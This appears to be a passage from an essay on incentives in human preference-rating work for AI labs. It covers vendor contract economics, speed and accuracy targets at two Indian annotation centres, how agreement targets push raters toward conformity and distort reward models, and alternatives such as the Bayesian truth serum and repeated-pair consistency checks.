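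### Adding the vendor to the model

Liu and colleagues' model has a company and a rater but no vendor. The following extension adds one, using invented dollar figures.

Suppose the lab checks 20 items and renews the contract if the vendor passes. The vendor will spend money on careful work if

(1 − λ) × V × (increase in the chance of passing) > cost of care

where V is the profit it expects from renewal and λ is the chance that the lab will leave whatever the result. Suppose that V is $1 million, λ is zero, and raising every rater's θ from 0.6 to 1 costs $200,000.

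| | Golden questions, pass mark 17 | 60–40 pairs checked against the majority, pass mark 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of renewal if θ = 1 | 98% | 60% |
| Chance of renewal if θ = 0.6 | 29% | 45% |
| Value of careful work to the vendor | About $690,000 | About $146,000 |
| Does the vendor pay for it? | Yes | No |

If this lab is the vendor's only client, losing the contract also means closing the business. Suppose closing costs another $500,000 in severance and debts. Careful work on the contested pairs is then worth about $218,000 to the vendor, which now pays for it. In this example, depending on one client makes the vendor more careful, which is consistent with the argument for large buyers.

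But the vendor could pass more cheaply by spending $50,000 to train raters to choose whichever reply they expect most people to prefer. If they guess the majority correctly 80% of the time, the vendor passes 99% of the time. This is worth about $540,000 more than continuing with careless work, or about $810,000 more when closing costs are included. Depending on one client therefore also increases the vendor's incentive to game the test.

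The vendor can't see θ either. Its simplest way to manage raters is to give each of them the lab's test and tie their pay or future work to the score. A weakness in the lab's test then becomes a weakness in the raters' targets.

A vendor with one client also has more to lose from an unlucky sample than a vendor with 20 clients. It therefore has good reason to make its results more predictable, and can do so by asking for easier items or by dropping raters whose answers often differ from the others'.

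In the model, careless raters choose at random, which makes them easier to catch than many real careless raters. Some raters on Scale AI's Bulba project submitted chatbot text, which can look more polished than honest work. A rater can also be right much of the time by always choosing the longer reply.

### Targets at two Indian companies' worksites

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how targets work in practice. In the summer of 2022, Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours at two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns, watching eight teams and talking to raters, team leaders and managers. Both centres got their work from one company, which the researchers call Data Futures. The raters matched products for price comparison, outlined buildings on maps, and checked bills from cashierless shops. They did not compare chatbot answers, but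 the relationship between client, vendor and rater was much the same as in that work.

Some clients paid for a volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day, and others for a number of full-time workers. Raters had speed targets under both arrangements. On one project, a team leader told raters they could go to lunch only if they had completed 25 items in each hour. Tasks arrived irregularly at the shops, so managers there tracked each rater's average time per task and coloured the figure red if it was over the agreed limit.

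The vendor and client set these targets by having a team try the new task for about an hour, and the client had to approve the result. On one mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70, which would cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. A senior manager complained that clients ignored the effect of repeating a task all day, since nobody can keep up the pace of the first hour.

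The vendor was in a weak position to argue against higher targets because, while team leaders tried to keep them reasonable, senior managers were asking the same clients for more work. One account had grown from five people to more than 1,500 in ten years. A vendor hoping for that kind of growth has a strong reason to accept a target of ten more tasks an hour and press its raters to meet it.

Raters also had accuracy targets. Whenever a checker changed an answer, the centre recorded the original as the rater's error. Speed, accuracy and a "goodwill" score for things like flexibility and unplanned leave went into a rating from 1 to 4. One rater and her colleagues couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. A colleague advised her to skip it, because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture.

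This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rater gets 98% of clear items right, while checkers overturn 40% of the rater's answers to ambiguous ones. If one item in ten is ambiguous, the rater's accuracy is about 94%. The rater can raise it to 98% by skipping all the ambiguous items. The vendor can then report better quality, but the client gets no human judgment on the items its model probably finds hardest.

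The targets also did not include the help raters gave each other. Raters often tilted their screens towards a neighbour to ask for a second opinion. In one case, three or four raters worked together on a single shopping bill, each following a different child who was grabbing things from the shelves. The centre could credit only one of them with the answer in its records. Helping a colleague took time and added nothing to a rater's own count, although the researchers thought this help was essential to accurate work.

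One finding doesn't fit the simple vendor model. At the centre that checked shopping bills, the vendor checked every task at its own expense and reported 99.5% accuracy, even though a manager said the client was "not that focussed on quality". Under the model above, the vendor should have saved the money. But the client was paying for a number of workers, and the manager hoped the results would persuade it to pay for quality checkers as well. This is encouraging for buyers because it means some vendors will invest in quality before a client demands it, although the vendor could recover the expense only if the client agreed to the proposal.

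The study shows how the targets affected raters' behaviour, but it doesn't measure their effect on the accuracy of the finished data. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues gained access to the two centres through Data Futures, so the centres may be better run than most.

### Agreement targets and minority views

A question about which reply is better may not have a correct answer, unlike the question about the film or video game, which had one even if nobody could find it. When there is no correct answer, an agreement target can penalise an honest rater for having an unusual opinion.

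Suppose that 70% of people in a rater's community prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, but only 30% of people in the checking expert's community do. If both judge carefully, they agree 42% of the time. A rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time, and one who always picks the gentle reply agrees 70% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' formula, c is negative when careful raters and experts tend to prefer opposite replies, so more care means less agreement. A rater whose pay depends on the match would do best to ignore their own opinion and pick the reply the expert is likely to prefer.

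This affects the model as well as the rater. The table shows a pair of replies that honest raters would split 70 to 30. The last column is the difference in score between the two replies that a reward model would learn if it fitted the raters' choices exactly. It is based on Meta's training formula for Llama 2, leaving out the adjustment for how strong a preference is.

| Raters' behaviour | Share choosing the popular reply | How often two raters agree | Difference in score |
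|---|---|---|---|
| All judge carefully | 70% | 58% | 0.85 |
| All guess on two items in five | 62% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Two thirds of the minority switch to the popular reply | 90% | 82% | 2.20 |

Guessing makes people's preference look weaker than it is, while conformity makes it look much stronger. A chatbot trained on conforming raters' scores would learn to favour the popular reply more than people's real opinions justify. A lab that judged quality by agreement between raters would rank the conforming raters highest.

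There is some evidence that conformity harms group judgment. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people answered general knowledge questions. Groups were less accurate when members could see each other's answers. Individual errors are less likely to cancel out when people copy each other. But raters usually can't see each other's answers and have to guess what others will choose, so the effect on them may differ.

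There is also a good case for agreement targets, which are cheap and can improve work on questions that have correct answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk and found that people did best when their pay depended on anticipating their fellow workers' answers. Penalising disagreement, one of the two most successful schemes, added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Ho and colleagues note that the payments at stake were only 3 cents on top of 30. Thinking about what others will answer may make people reread the question.

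Agreement is also a reasonable target when the buyer wants raters to apply a rule. If a lab has defined what counts as a threat, it needs raters to follow that definition rather than their own. Frequent disagreement then suggests that the instructions are unclear or that some raters haven't read them. The case for targeting agreement is much weaker when the lab wants to know what people prefer.

The Bayesian truth serum, the other leading scheme in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment, has a more promising design for such questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of raters prefer the blunt reply but the group predicted only 15%, those who chose it earn more even though they are in the minority. The scheme is harder to explain to raters than a simple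 agreement score, and they might not trust it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that vendors show each rater some pairs twice, far enough apart that the rater has probably forgotten the first answer, and count how often the two answers match. If careful raters give the same answer 99% of the time, a rater with θ = 0.6 will do so only about 79% of the time. Each repeated pair is therefore more informative than a golden question in the earlier example. This method also leaves raters free to disagree with everyone else.

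However, a consistent rater is not always careful. Someone who always picks the longer reply will pass every consistency check without reading either reply, while a careful rater may fail one by honestly changing their mind about a close choice. A vendor could catch the first rater by adding golden questions in which the longer reply is clearly wrong. To protect the second, it could run a pilot to find pairs on which careful people rarely change their minds, and repeat only those.
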